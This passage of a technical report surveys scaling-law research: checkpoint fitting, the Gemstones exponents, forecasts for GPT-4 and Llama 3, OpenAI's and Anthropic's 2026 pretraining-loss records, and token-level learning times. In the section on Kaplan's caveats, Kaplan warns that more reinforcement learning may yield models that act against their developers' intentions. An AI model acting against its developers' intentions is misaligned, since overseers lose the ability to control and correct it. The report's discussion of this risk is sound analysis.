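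Choshen and colleagues also tested whether a new model family needs its own scaling law. They took the two numbers in the model-size term, A and α, from a law published for other models, and fitted only E, B and β. With checkpoints from OLMo models of 1 billion parameters, they predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%. For OPT, the same method's predictions of the 175-billion-parameter model's loss were off by 37%, 25% and 15% when made from models with 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. The error grew with the gap in size, as it would if the borrowed term didn't suit OPT.

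### Intermediate checkpoints and the number of models

Hoffmann and colleagues used only final losses in Approaches 2 and 3. Choshen and colleagues also included losses from intermediate checkpoints, which they call unprincipled, and this made the predictions substantially more accurate.

One likely reason is that in many published model families, every model is trained on the same number of tokens, D. The final losses then contain no information about the data term, so B and β can't be estimated from them alone. Checkpoints provide many values of D for each model.

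Hoffmann and colleagues found that a loss measured partway through a learning-rate schedule is higher than it would be if the schedule had ended there, so a data term fitted to such losses partly describes the schedule. This has little effect on predictions for a larger model that follows the same schedule, because its own mid-schedule losses are too high in the same way. It could have more effect on estimates of the best split between model size and data, which Choshen and colleagues did not test in these comparisons.

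Choshen and colleagues found that fits to training checkpoints could often predict the final loss if they left out roughly the first 10% of training. Kaplan and colleagues had left out only the warmup, a much smaller share. Early in training, the loss falls steeply and doesn't follow the fitted formula, so including those checkpoints makes the fit worse at predicting the final loss.

A developer can also predict a model's final loss from the early part of its training run. The prediction becomes reliable about a third of the way through, so a developer can use it to decide whether to stop a disappointing run, but not to plan the run beforehand.

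For a fixed number of models, fitting the law to larger ones gave better forecasts because it reduced the range of extrapolation. But the fits were noisy, and one outlying model could cause a large error. In families with few models, using more compute for the fit did not reliably reduce the error. Choshen and colleagues therefore found that many small, partly trained models were often a better use of compute than a few large ones.

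Their main fits used squared errors, but they repeated the analysis with the Huber loss and found the same trends. This makes sense if the large errors come from whole runs. In a fit to four models, one bad run contributes perhaps a quarter of the checkpoints, all with errors in the same direction. The Huber loss limits the influence of each checkpoint but not their combined influence, so a few hundred checkpoints from one unlucky run can still move the curve. Because those checkpoints share a random seed and a learning rate, counting them as independent measurements would make the fit look far more certain than it is.

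### How the choice of points changes the Gemstones exponents

Choshen and colleagues mostly tested predictions of loss. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) tested the exponent for the best model size. The team trained 22 models for the purpose, with 50 million to 2 billion parameters. Their shapes vary much more than in earlier studies, with widths from 256 to 3,072 and between 3 and 80 layers. Each model trained on 350 billion tokens, and the team saved a checkpoint every 2 billion tokens, more than 4,000 in all.

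After a short warmup, the learning rate stayed constant, so no checkpoint comes from the middle of a decay schedule. McLeish and colleagues also made two smaller sets. For one, they took checkpoints from the first 100 billion tokens and trained each for another 10% of its tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero. For the other, they trained every model for 100 billion tokens at half the usual learning rate.

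They adapted Approach 1 to these models. With so many shapes, some models are never the best at any compute value, and the best ones are far apart. They kept only the corners of the lower convex hull, the points a string would touch if pulled tight beneath all the loss curves, instead of taking the lowest loss at each of hundreds of compute values. For Approach 3, they used the Huber loss on log residuals with δ = 0.0001.

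The table gives the fitted exponent for model size, counting embeddings. Besiroglu and colleagues' value for the Chinchilla runs is 0.51.

| Points in the fit | Approach 1 | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All main checkpoints | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| After 120 billion tokens | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Learning rate lowered to zero | 0.60 | 0.70 |

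For Approach 1, the choice of checkpoints moves the exponent from below Chinchilla's value to 0.80, which is above Kaplan's 0.73. The 0.80 comes from using only checkpoints with at least 120 billion tokens. At these checkpoints, even the largest model has trained on at least 60 tokens per parameter, and the smallest on at least 2,400, so all of the models are past the Chinchilla ratio. The best available choice at a given compute budget therefore tends to be the largest model that the budget can train on 120 billion tokens. The size of that model grows in direct proportion to compute, which pulls the exponent towards 1.

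Approach 3's estimates vary less, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. On the full set of checkpoints, the two approaches give exponents of 0.46 and 0.70 for how optimal model size grows with compute. If both recommend the same model size at one compute budget, their recommendations differ by a factor of about five at a budget a thousand times larger.

The mix of checkpoints may contribute to the high Approach 3 values. A model with 2 billion parameters reaches 20 tokens per parameter after 40 billion tokens, so 155 of its 175 main checkpoints lie beyond that ratio. The share is even higher for the smaller models. Since each checkpoint counts as one point, the fit mostly describes models trained on far more data than is compute-optimal. Those checkpoints are useful for other purposes, since frontier models train on up to 100 times the Chinchilla amount of data (Patel and Han, 2026,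 *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*).

McLeish and colleagues also tested how much the fit depends on which models a study includes. They picked five of their models that were similar in size and shape to ones in the Chinchilla paper, and kept only the checkpoints whose token counts nearly matched. This lowered the Approach 3 exponent from 0.70 to 0.63 on their own data. The same reduction raised it from 0.51 to 0.61 on the recovered Chinchilla runs, enough to double the recommended model size after a thousandfold increase in compute. Because the exponent moved in opposite directions on the two datasets, a researcher with only a few models has no simple correction to apply.

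### Forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

The largest Gemstones model has 2 billion parameters. Developers have occasionally published forecasts for much larger runs, and the best known is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law in compute, with a floor on the loss, to smaller models trained with the same method, each using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and used none of the run's partial results. GPT-4's final loss, measured on code from OpenAI's internal codebase that was not in the training set, was very close to the fitted curve.

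A forecast this far beyond the small runs could easily have failed, as the straight line through the four invented runs did over a shorter range. GPT-4's result is good evidence that a smooth curve with a constant can hold over four orders of magnitude of compute when the training recipe stays the same. It is harder to tell from this result how accurate the forecast was, because OpenAI plotted compute only relative to GPT-4's and gave no numerical error for the forecast.

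*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a related test by Meta. The small models were trained with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs, and the largest Llama 3 model with 3.8 × 10²⁵. Meta forecast benchmark scores in two steps. It first fitted the relation between training compute and the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating this loss to accuracy, using the small models and the older Llama 2 models. For ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was slightly below the large model's actual score.

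An error in either step would spoil the result, which makes this a harder test. However, the Llama 2 models had used far more compute than the small runs. This made the task easier, because Meta did not have to estimate the whole S-shaped curve from weak models.

Neither forecast tests the recommended split between model size and data. OpenAI and Meta each trained only one model at the target scale, and a model twice the size trained on half the data might have done slightly better or worse. DeepMind's comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher is unusual because it has two models trained with about the same compute. Developers also have less reason to publish forecasts that failed. The errors Choshen and colleagues report include the bad cases, so they are probably a better guide to how accurate ordinary forecasts are.

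### OpenAI's record for 13 models

In November 2026, OpenAI published a longer record, in which Pachocki gave the pretraining loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. The first value is about 0.99 and GPT-4's is about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, which began to produce major results in mathematics, has a loss of about 0.76. These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's partly because code is more predictable than ordinary text.

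*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It plots loss against release date and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

The size of the change is clearer than its exact shape, because two joined lines have four adjustable numbers, including the date of the break, and there are at most 13 points. The points also do not come from 13 separate pretraining runs. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports losses between 0.902 and 0.904 for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which suggests that they share a base model or have very similar ones.

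The earlier line also averages over an uneven period. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, more than a slope of 0.022 would produce in three years. After that the loss hardly moved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 differs little from GPT-4, despite being released almost three years later, and dates the renewed progress from GPT-5.3. A better description might be a drop, a long plateau and another drop.

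Part of the plateau could come from how the loss was measured. Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the new tokenizer puts 5% more text into each token, an equally good model has 5% more to predict per token, and its loss rises from 0.91 to about 0.96. That rise would hide a real improvement of the same size.

A tokenizer change is a less plausible explanation for the fall in 2026. Each token would have to contain about 16% less text to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 without any improvement in the model, but OpenAI's earlier change was to a larger vocabulary. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI's admission that the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts the acceleration is an artefact but doesn't rule it out.

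### Why a trend over time is not a scaling law

A scaling law applies to a single training method, but OpenAI's record plots loss against date. Between two dates, a developer may increase compute, collect better text, change the architecture and improve the optimiser, and the record doesn't separate their effects. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis, which would at least account for compute.

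It's still possible to work out what a fixed law would require. If L = E + A / C^α, the rate at which loss falls over time is

α × (L − E) × (yearly growth in ln C).

As the loss L approaches its floor E, the loss curve flattens even if compute C keeps growing at a steady rate. For the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, ln C would have to grow at least 7.1 times as fast. If compute had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow by a factor of at least 2^7.1, or about 137, each year.

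A single large jump in compute after a long pause could produce a steep line like this for a few months. gw (2026) gives a similar explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a forum post, and criticises METR's analysis for omitting it. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research in one model around March 2026, and quickly scaled up further with compute it already had. If so, the steep line mostly reflects catching up and shouldn't last. gw presents this as the explanation that alternatives need to improve on, but does not claim to have proved it.

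Changes in data and methods can also have large effects. Patel and Han estimated these effects by combining each year's publicly known training method with that year's public text, from 2019 to 2025, and training small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the better data had the same effect as 12.0 times as much compute, and the better methods the same effect as 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, a developer using 2025 data and methods needs about 1/44 of the compute to get the same result as with those of 2019. A scaling law fitted to models trained with 2019 data and methods would therefore predict the loss of 2025 models badly, even if it described 2019 models perfectly.

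Patel and Han compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because the models had trained on different texts and their losses were not comparable. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Their factors are therefore a rough guide to how far a recipe can shift the curve, not an estimate for OpenAI's models.

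A steeper trend is thus compatible with every law in this report that assumes a fixed recipe, but it shows how quickly such a law, or a line drawn through past releases, can become out of date. At the old slope, loss would have fallen from 0.90 at the start of 2026 to about 0.88 by the end of the year, but OpenAI had already gone below 0.80 by November. The new slope may be no more reliable. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Starting from 0.76, loss would reach that range in five to six months at the recent slope, compared with around three years at the older one.

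Small runs can also mislead researchers who use them to choose a training recipe. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods whose benefit is small or negative at low compute and grows with scale. In one of Davidson's invented examples, a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If this factor grows by a constant ratio with each tenfold increase in compute, it is only 0.66 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, so the method needs about 50% more compute than the old one. A team that compared the two methods only at 10¹⁸ FLOPs would reject the one that is better at large scale. Fitting a separate scaling law to each method over several compute budgets could reveal the growing advantage, if the small runs are precise enough to show a difference in slope.

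### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's caveats

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published its own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model's loss is much lower than earlier models', according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Because a second developer's loss has also fallen sharply in recent models, OpenAI's acceleration is less likely to be only a fault in one small test set. But Kaplan notes that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

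Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including some that were the most capable of their time. Outsiders had generally assumed more. This suggests that better data and methods account for a good part of the progress, although an upper limit on compute for most of the models is not enough to fit a scaling law.

Kaplan's main objection to Pachocki's proposal is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect training done afterwards. Most developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on practice tasks. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and Faisal gives the figures.

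| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores span 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. An accurate forecast of a large run's loss can therefore be a poor forecast of what the finished product will do.

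Kaplan's other two objections are to using loss as a limit on AI development. A developer could change its training so that the measured loss looks worse while the model is just as capable, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) explains. A limit on pretraining alone might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Loss has been fairly predictable while developers were trying to minimise it, but records from companies with a reason to keep it above a limit would be harder to interpret for forecasting.

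## Whether single test examples and tokens follow the aggregate curve

The loss on a single token or document could follow the same smooth curve as the aggregate loss, or it could behave quite differently, with the differences averaging out.

### How different curves can share one average

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tokens, each token has a loss of 3 nats until the model learns it and zero afterwards. The number of unlearned tokens halves with each tenfold increase in scale.

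| Scale, relative to the start | Tokens not yet learned | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 500 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 250 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 0.38 |

The average loss follows a power law with an exponent of 0.30, although no single token's loss does. The exponent depends only on when the steps occur. Each step lowers the average by 0.003 nats, far less than the 0.02 nats of variation between random seeds, so the curve looks smooth.

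An average can also hide smooth curves with different exponents. For example, the loss on every token might start at 1 nat and follow a power law, with an exponent of 0.1 for half the tokens and 0.5 for the other half.

| Scale | Slow half | Fast half | Average | Local exponent of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

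The local exponent is an average of 0.1 and 0.5, weighted by each half's remaining loss. As the fast half's loss shrinks, the exponent drifts towards 0.1, so the curve flattens on log-log axes, much like a curve with a floor. A power law plus a constant, fitted through all three averages, has a floor of 0.15 nats, although neither half has one. The fit misses the true average by 0.023 nats at a scale of 10 and by 0.008 nats at a scale of 1,000. If every token also had 1.5 nats of real irreducible loss, these misses would be about 1.1% and 0.5% of the total, which is hard to tell from seed noise. But at a scale of 10⁸, the fit would put the reducible part of the loss at 0.15 nats when the true value is 0.08.

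A good fit to the aggregate loss can't show whether the losses on individual tokens change abruptly, improve smoothly at different rates or all change in the same way. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the loss separately on different parts of the test set.

### Losses on other kinds of text

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models only on WebText2 but also tested them on books, Wikipedia and web pages from Common Crawl. On each source, the loss was a power law in model size with nearly the same exponent as on WebText2. The gap between the loss on each source and the WebText2 loss was small and grew very slowly with model size. A model's loss on the other text depended almost entirely on its WebText2 loss, and not on its depth or how long it had trained.

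Parallel loss curves have different fitted exponents, but the difference is small here. Under the model-size law, which has an exponent of 0.076, the WebText2 loss falls from 4.02 nats at 1 million parameters to 2.38 at 1 billion. On text where the loss is always 0.3 nats higher, the fitted exponent over that range would be 0.069.

Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents for how the best model size grows with compute are also similar across datasets, at 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on GitHub code. These exponents depend only on the ratio of α to β, so similar values don't imply that loss falls at similar rates. If α and β were both 0.1 on one dataset and both 0.5 on another, the best model size would grow as C^0.50 on each, but loss would fall much faster on the second. Henighan and colleagues found a similar pattern across different kinds of data.

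| Data | Exponent of loss with model size | Exponent of best model size with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.070 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8 by 8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.16 | 0.69 |

The language fit has no irreducible-loss term, which lowers its exponent. Even among the other four fits, the loss exponents differ by almost a factor of two, while the exponents for the best model size differ by at most 0.07. Similar model-size exponents are therefore weak evidence that the losses scale alike.

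Each of these losses is still an average over many kinds of token. Books and Wikipedia could have the same exponent simply because they contain similar mixtures of easy and hard tokens.

### A thousand single images

Henighan and colleagues measured the loss of each of their models on 1,000 randomly chosen test images of 32 by 32 pixels. In essentially all cases, the loss on a single image followed a smooth power law in model size plus a constant.

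They also ranked the 1,000 losses for each model and tracked seven percentiles, from the 1st to the 99th. All seven followed the same kind of curve. The single-image curves are stronger evidence, because the image at a given percentile can change from one model to the next. An individual image's loss could therefore vary erratically even if the percentiles do not.

Images can follow the same type of curve and still improve by different amounts. Between models with 100,000 and 400 million parameters, the loss improved most on complex, colourful scenes with people or crowds, and least on black-and-white images and those with a simple background. Henighan and colleagues report no exponents for single images, so their result doesn't show that the exponent is the same for each.

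Their mathematics problems varied more. The loss fell smoothly with model size at each difficulty level, but the exponents and floors differed between levels. At some levels within the training range, the power laws were distorted, perhaps because of memorization. The problem generator can make only about 1,000 different problems at level 3, so each appears many times in training, but it can make about 10 billion at level 10, and some of those may never appear.

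The evidence is thinner for text. Henighan and colleagues report that a "quick inspection" of random text sequences showed the same patterns as the images. They also tracked the probability that GPT-3 models of different sizes gave to the answers to a few simple questions. When asked for 6 times 4, the smallest models gave some probability to small numbers near those in the question, somewhat larger models gave some to multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest confidently chose 24. The loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as the models grew, even though the type of answer they favored changed.

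### Loss by position in the text

Loss varies clearly with a token's position in a passage. In Kaplan and colleagues' models, loss fell steadily as model size increased at every position except the first, where a model has no earlier text to use. Within each model, loss fell as a power law in token position, and the exponent was larger for larger models.

Henighan and colleagues later approximated the loss at position t as

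L(N) + (U − L(N)) / t^p,

where U is the loss of a model that knows only how common each token is, and p is a power below 1 that hardly depends on model size. At the first position, the loss is U for every model. If p is 0.5, a larger model that lowers L(N) by 0.10 nats lowers the loss by 0.05 nats at position 4 and by 0.09 at position 100. The aggregate loss therefore combines positions that benefit from scale by very different amounts.

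A token's position in a passage also affects when a model gets better at predicting it. Kaplan and colleagues found that models learn short-range patterns before long-range ones. Some of the differences between positions reflect how a model uses its capacity, since modest-sized models trained on passages of only 8 tokens predicted very early tokens better than the largest models trained on passages of the usual length.

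### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the idea of many small steps into a theory. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, which the model has either learned or not. It learns the most frequently used ones first. If the k-th quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), then after learning n quanta the model has a loss of

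L = E + constant × n^−α.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta learned, n, grows in proportion to model size, and the model-size exponent is α. The model also needs a minimum number of examples to learn each quantum. About D × n^−(α+1) of the D training examples use the n-th quantum, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)). The data exponent is therefore α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the model-size exponent.

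Later analysis has weakened the evidence for that prediction. The original Chinchilla fit had exponents of 0.339 for model size and 0.285 for data. Given that model-size exponent, the theory predicts 0.253 for data, and Michaud and colleagues noted that the Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to their prediction than to equality. But in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, the data exponent is larger than the model-size exponent (0.366 versus 0.348), while the theory predicts 0.258. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the number of learned skills grows in proportion to training steps. This makes the exponents for model size and training steps equal, which seems closer to published results, though the paper doesn't claim that the model fully describes scaling.

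Michaud and colleagues tested their theory on an artificial dataset of 500 small puzzles, some much more common than others. A network learned each puzzle suddenly, while its average loss fell smoothly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues later solved a simple mathematical model of the same task in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024). In their model, each skill emerges along an S-shaped curve.

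Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters on about 10 million tokens. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. They left the largest model out of the fit because it broke the trend. The loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. The losses on individual tokens also did not form two separate groups, as they would if every token were either learned or unlearned.

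The theory can explain a token whose loss falls gradually as one that depends on many quanta. Because the theory can fit both abrupt and gradual curves, it is hard to refute. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also note that, with only one run at each model size, the abrupt drops could be noise.

### Estimating when a model learns each token

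Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested the idea on much more data. They considered three possible sources of the power law in the aggregate loss:

- the training process as a whole, including the optimiser, the schedule and noise
- the loss on each token, if it follows a power law itself
- differences in when the model learns each token.

They argue that differences in timing produce the power law. When they compared the same tokens across three runs with different random seeds, the losses fell at similar times and in similar ways. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, had also found that learning curves for single tokens were reproducible. These results are evidence against noise as the source of the power law, but changing the seed can't rule out the optimiser or the schedule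 as the source.

Wang and colleagues fitted each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that here runs downwards:

loss = final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here a is the position on the scaling axis, such as the training step. The learning time τ is the midpoint of the drop, and λ sets how sharp the drop is. If a token's loss falls from 4 nats to 1 with τ = 50 and λ = 0.3, it is 3.86 at a = 40, 2.50 at a = 50 and 1.14 at a = 60.

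The slope of this curve is a pulse centred on the token's learning time τ, so the token contributes to the fall in aggregate loss mainly around then. Wang and colleagues averaged the pulses to get one typical shape, placed a copy at every token's learning time, and added the copies to reconstruct the slope of the aggregate loss. If the pulses are narrow and similar, that slope depends mostly on how many tokens the model is learning at each point.

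For the aggregate loss to follow a power law with exponent α, the number of tokens learned per step must then fall as τ^−(α+1). How often quanta are used falls with the same power in Michaud and colleagues' theory. With α = 0.3, the number of tokens learned per step falls by a factor of 20 for each tenfold increase in training.

They carried out over 110 runs on three axes, using a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code.

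| Axis | Parameters | Training tokens | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training step | 1.5 billion | 300 billion | 3 |
| Amount of data | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion | 50 |
| Model size | About 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion | 60 |

The largest model and the longest training came from different runs. The 6-billion-parameter model was trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, far below the Chinchilla ratio of 20. For the data and model-size axes, Wang and colleagues tuned the settings and used the lowest loss they could reach at each scale.

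On all three axes, the number of tokens fell as learning time increased, roughly following a power law. The reconstructed slope closely matched the measured slope of the aggregate loss. In further tests of a 19-million-parameter model with four combinations of training text and tokenizer, the reconstruction explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the slope.

On average, the model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then those from mathematics and factual knowledge, and then those from reasoning, question answering and code. It learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a few preceding words before those that needed a long context. The last finding agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' results on token position.

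An experiment with artificial arithmetic problems gives more direct evidence that the mix of difficulties shapes the curve. The training data contained equal shares of expressions of ten different lengths. The model learned short expressions first, and its average loss fell in a nearly straight line instead of following a power law. However, each problem had a single correct answer, so learning may be more abrupt than with ordinary text.

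### Using learning times to choose training text

Wang and colleagues also used learning times to change the training data. They estimated these times for 1 billion tokens with a 290-million-parameter model, then ranked texts by the share of their tokens learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they resumed training at step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked texts and fewer of the lowest-ranked, validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

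In another experiment, they fitted a curve to the loss on each text and used it to predict which texts would improve most at each stage. Updating the training mix throughout a run of 5 billion tokens made training about 1.12 times as fast.

These results show that the timing is useful for choosing data, but not that tokens improve abruptly. A text whose loss falls quickly between steps 2,000 and 3,800 would be useful during that period whether its tokens improved abruptly or gradually. The second experiment even used power laws, which are smooth, to describe the texts' losses. How the value of one training example changes with dataset size is a separate question.

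### How far the sigmoid fits assume steps

A sigmoid has one drop between two flat stretches, so fitting one to each token's loss gives every token a single learning time, even if its loss falls gradually or in two stages. Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid to find the main drop and don't claim it describes the loss exactly.

The width of the drop would be better evidence of a step. At the median λ of 0.313, going from 10% to 90% of the drop takes 14 units on the training axis. The paper doesn't give a unit for λ, so we can't compare this width with the length of the run.

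The average of the fitted sigmoids matches the aggregate loss, but this is also a fairly weak test of the fits, because each sigmoid has four adjustable parameters and many of the errors on single tokens cancel out in the average. Other flexible curves might match the aggregate loss just as well.

The method may also explain part of the similarity between pulses. If Wang and colleagues calculated the pulses from the fitted sigmoids, as their formula suggests, all the pulses have the same basic shape and differ only in height and width. Their similarity measure ignores height and is not very sensitive to width. The pulses scored at least 0.999 for each of seven kinds of text, but two sigmoid pulses whose widths differ by 15% would still score about 0.996.

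Wang and colleagues reject power laws for single tokens on the basis of example curves. They show 50 more in an appendix, five from each tenth of the training range, but chose them for their clear signal. A better test would be to fit sigmoids and power laws to the same tokens and compare their predictions at checkpoints left out of the fit.

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* tracked losses on single tokens in OLMo-2 models and found that the curves varied widely, were often noisy and had no obvious shared form, though power laws fitted to them usually sloped downwards. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that softmax combined with cross-entropy loss slows training when one token is much more likely than the rest. This can make the aggregate loss fall as a power law in training time with an exponent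 of 1/3, even without any spread of learning times.

These objections affect only some of Wang and colleagues' evidence. A loss that stays flat for much of training and then falls doesn't follow a power law, and similar timing across seeds is hard to explain as noise. There is therefore strong evidence that models learn different tokens at different times, but weaker evidence that most tokens improve in a single step.

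### Why an image can look smooth when its tokens don't

Henighan and colleagues' image curves are smooth, but the individual tokens could still be learned in steps. An image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 tokens, one for each of three colour values at every pixel. If each token's loss fell by 3 nats in one step, each step would lower the image's average loss by only about 0.001 nats. With the steps spread over many model sizes, the curve for the whole image would look smooth.

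If the loss on most of an image's tokens dropped within the same narrow range of model sizes, the image's average loss would drop there too. Henighan and colleagues saw smooth curves for almost all of their 1,000 images, so such clustered drops must be rare, at least in images.

Henighan and colleagues compared models of different sizes after training each for as long as was practical, whereas Wang and colleagues' longest experiment followed one model during training. If a small model learned a token at step 10,000 and a larger one learned it at step 7,000, both would show a sudden drop in loss on that token during training, but their final losses on it could be almost the same.

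Wang and colleagues' comparison of model sizes is closer to Henighan and colleagues' method, but they trained each model on only 10 billion tokens. Larger models learn more from the same amount of text, so a drop at a particular model size could partly reflect faster learning. Wang and colleagues checked different seeds only for the comparison across training steps. Michaud and colleagues found that most tokens improved at several model sizes. The evidence for a single drop is therefore weaker across model sizes than over training time.

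### Tokens that worsen or never improve

The aggregate loss can fall while the loss on many tokens rises. It falls by 0.05 nats if every token improves by that amount, but also if 30% of tokens improve by 0.5 nats, 20% worsen by 0.5 nats and the rest stay the same.

Wang and colleagues fit curves that allow a token's loss to rise, for example because the model forgets something, and they treat unlearned tokens as a separate group. They don't report what share of tokens in real text worsened or never improved, but they have published the loss curves of 1 million tokens, which other researchers could use to estimate it.

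In their arithmetic experiment, they trained one model on equal shares of each expression length and another mostly on short expressions, then tested both on the same 10,000 problems. Only 5,955 problems had a learning time within the measured range in both runs. The other 40% include problems that a model learned before the first measurement as well as problems it never learned, so 40% is not an estimate of the share that never improve.

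Michaud and colleagues found that in real text, token losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the aggregate loss came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats). Some of these tokens may be impossible to predict well, while others may depend on facts or skills that a larger model would learn. Loss on both kinds can stay flat over the range of scales studied, and a fit to the aggregate loss may include both in the irreducible loss E.

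## How the value of single training examples changes with dataset size

The tokens and images in the last section were test data. This section covers how much adding a single training example lowers the test loss, and how that effect changes as the dataset grows. The aggregate laws can't distinguish between training examples because D only counts tokens, so a clear explanation and a page of advertising count equally if they are the same length.

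Covert and colleagues object that some examples are much more useful than others, particularly in noisy web data. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) makes the same objection to later laws that also account for repeated data.

### From the aggregate curve to a single example

The marginal contribution of an example z to a training set S is the drop in test loss from adding it:

Δ(z, S) = L(S) − L(S with z added).

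It is positive if the example helps and negative if it does harm. It also depends on the rest of the set, since a review that closely resembles one already there adds little. Covert and colleagues therefore average it over many random sets of the same size k. Their proposed law for this average is

c(z) / k^α(z),

where each example has its own coefficient c and its own exponent α. The law has no constant like the irreducible loss E, because the value of one more example should shrink towards zero.

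The aggregate law already implies how fast the average example loses value. If the loss is E + b/k^λ, one more example lowers it by

b/k^λ − b/(k + 1)^λ ≈ λb / k^(λ+1).

The average contribution therefore has an exponent of λ + 1. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla law has a data exponent of 0.366, so the value of an average token falls with an exponent of 1.366. An average token is worth 1/23 as much when the dataset is ten times as large.

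Individual examples can lose value faster or more slowly than this. The table below shows the contributions of two invented examples, in millionths of a nat. Example A has c = 1 and α = 1.5, and example B has c = 0.05 and α = 1.

| Dataset size | Example A | Example B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 750 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 50 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Training example A is worth twice as much as example B in the smallest dataset and a fifth as much in the largest. They are worth the same when the dataset size k is 400, because k^0.5 then equals 20, the ratio of their coefficients. A developer who ranked them using a small dataset would choose the wrong one for a large dataset.

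The exponent of the average falls from 1.26 over the first tenfold increase to 1.13 over the second, moving towards the slower exponent as it did with the fast and slow tokens in the last section.

### Measuring a thousand film reviews

Covert and colleagues first tested the law on 1,000 IMDB film reviews. They trained a logistic regression model, a simple classifier, to label each review as positive or negative. Its inputs were numerical summaries of the reviews produced by BERT, an older language model that they did not train further.

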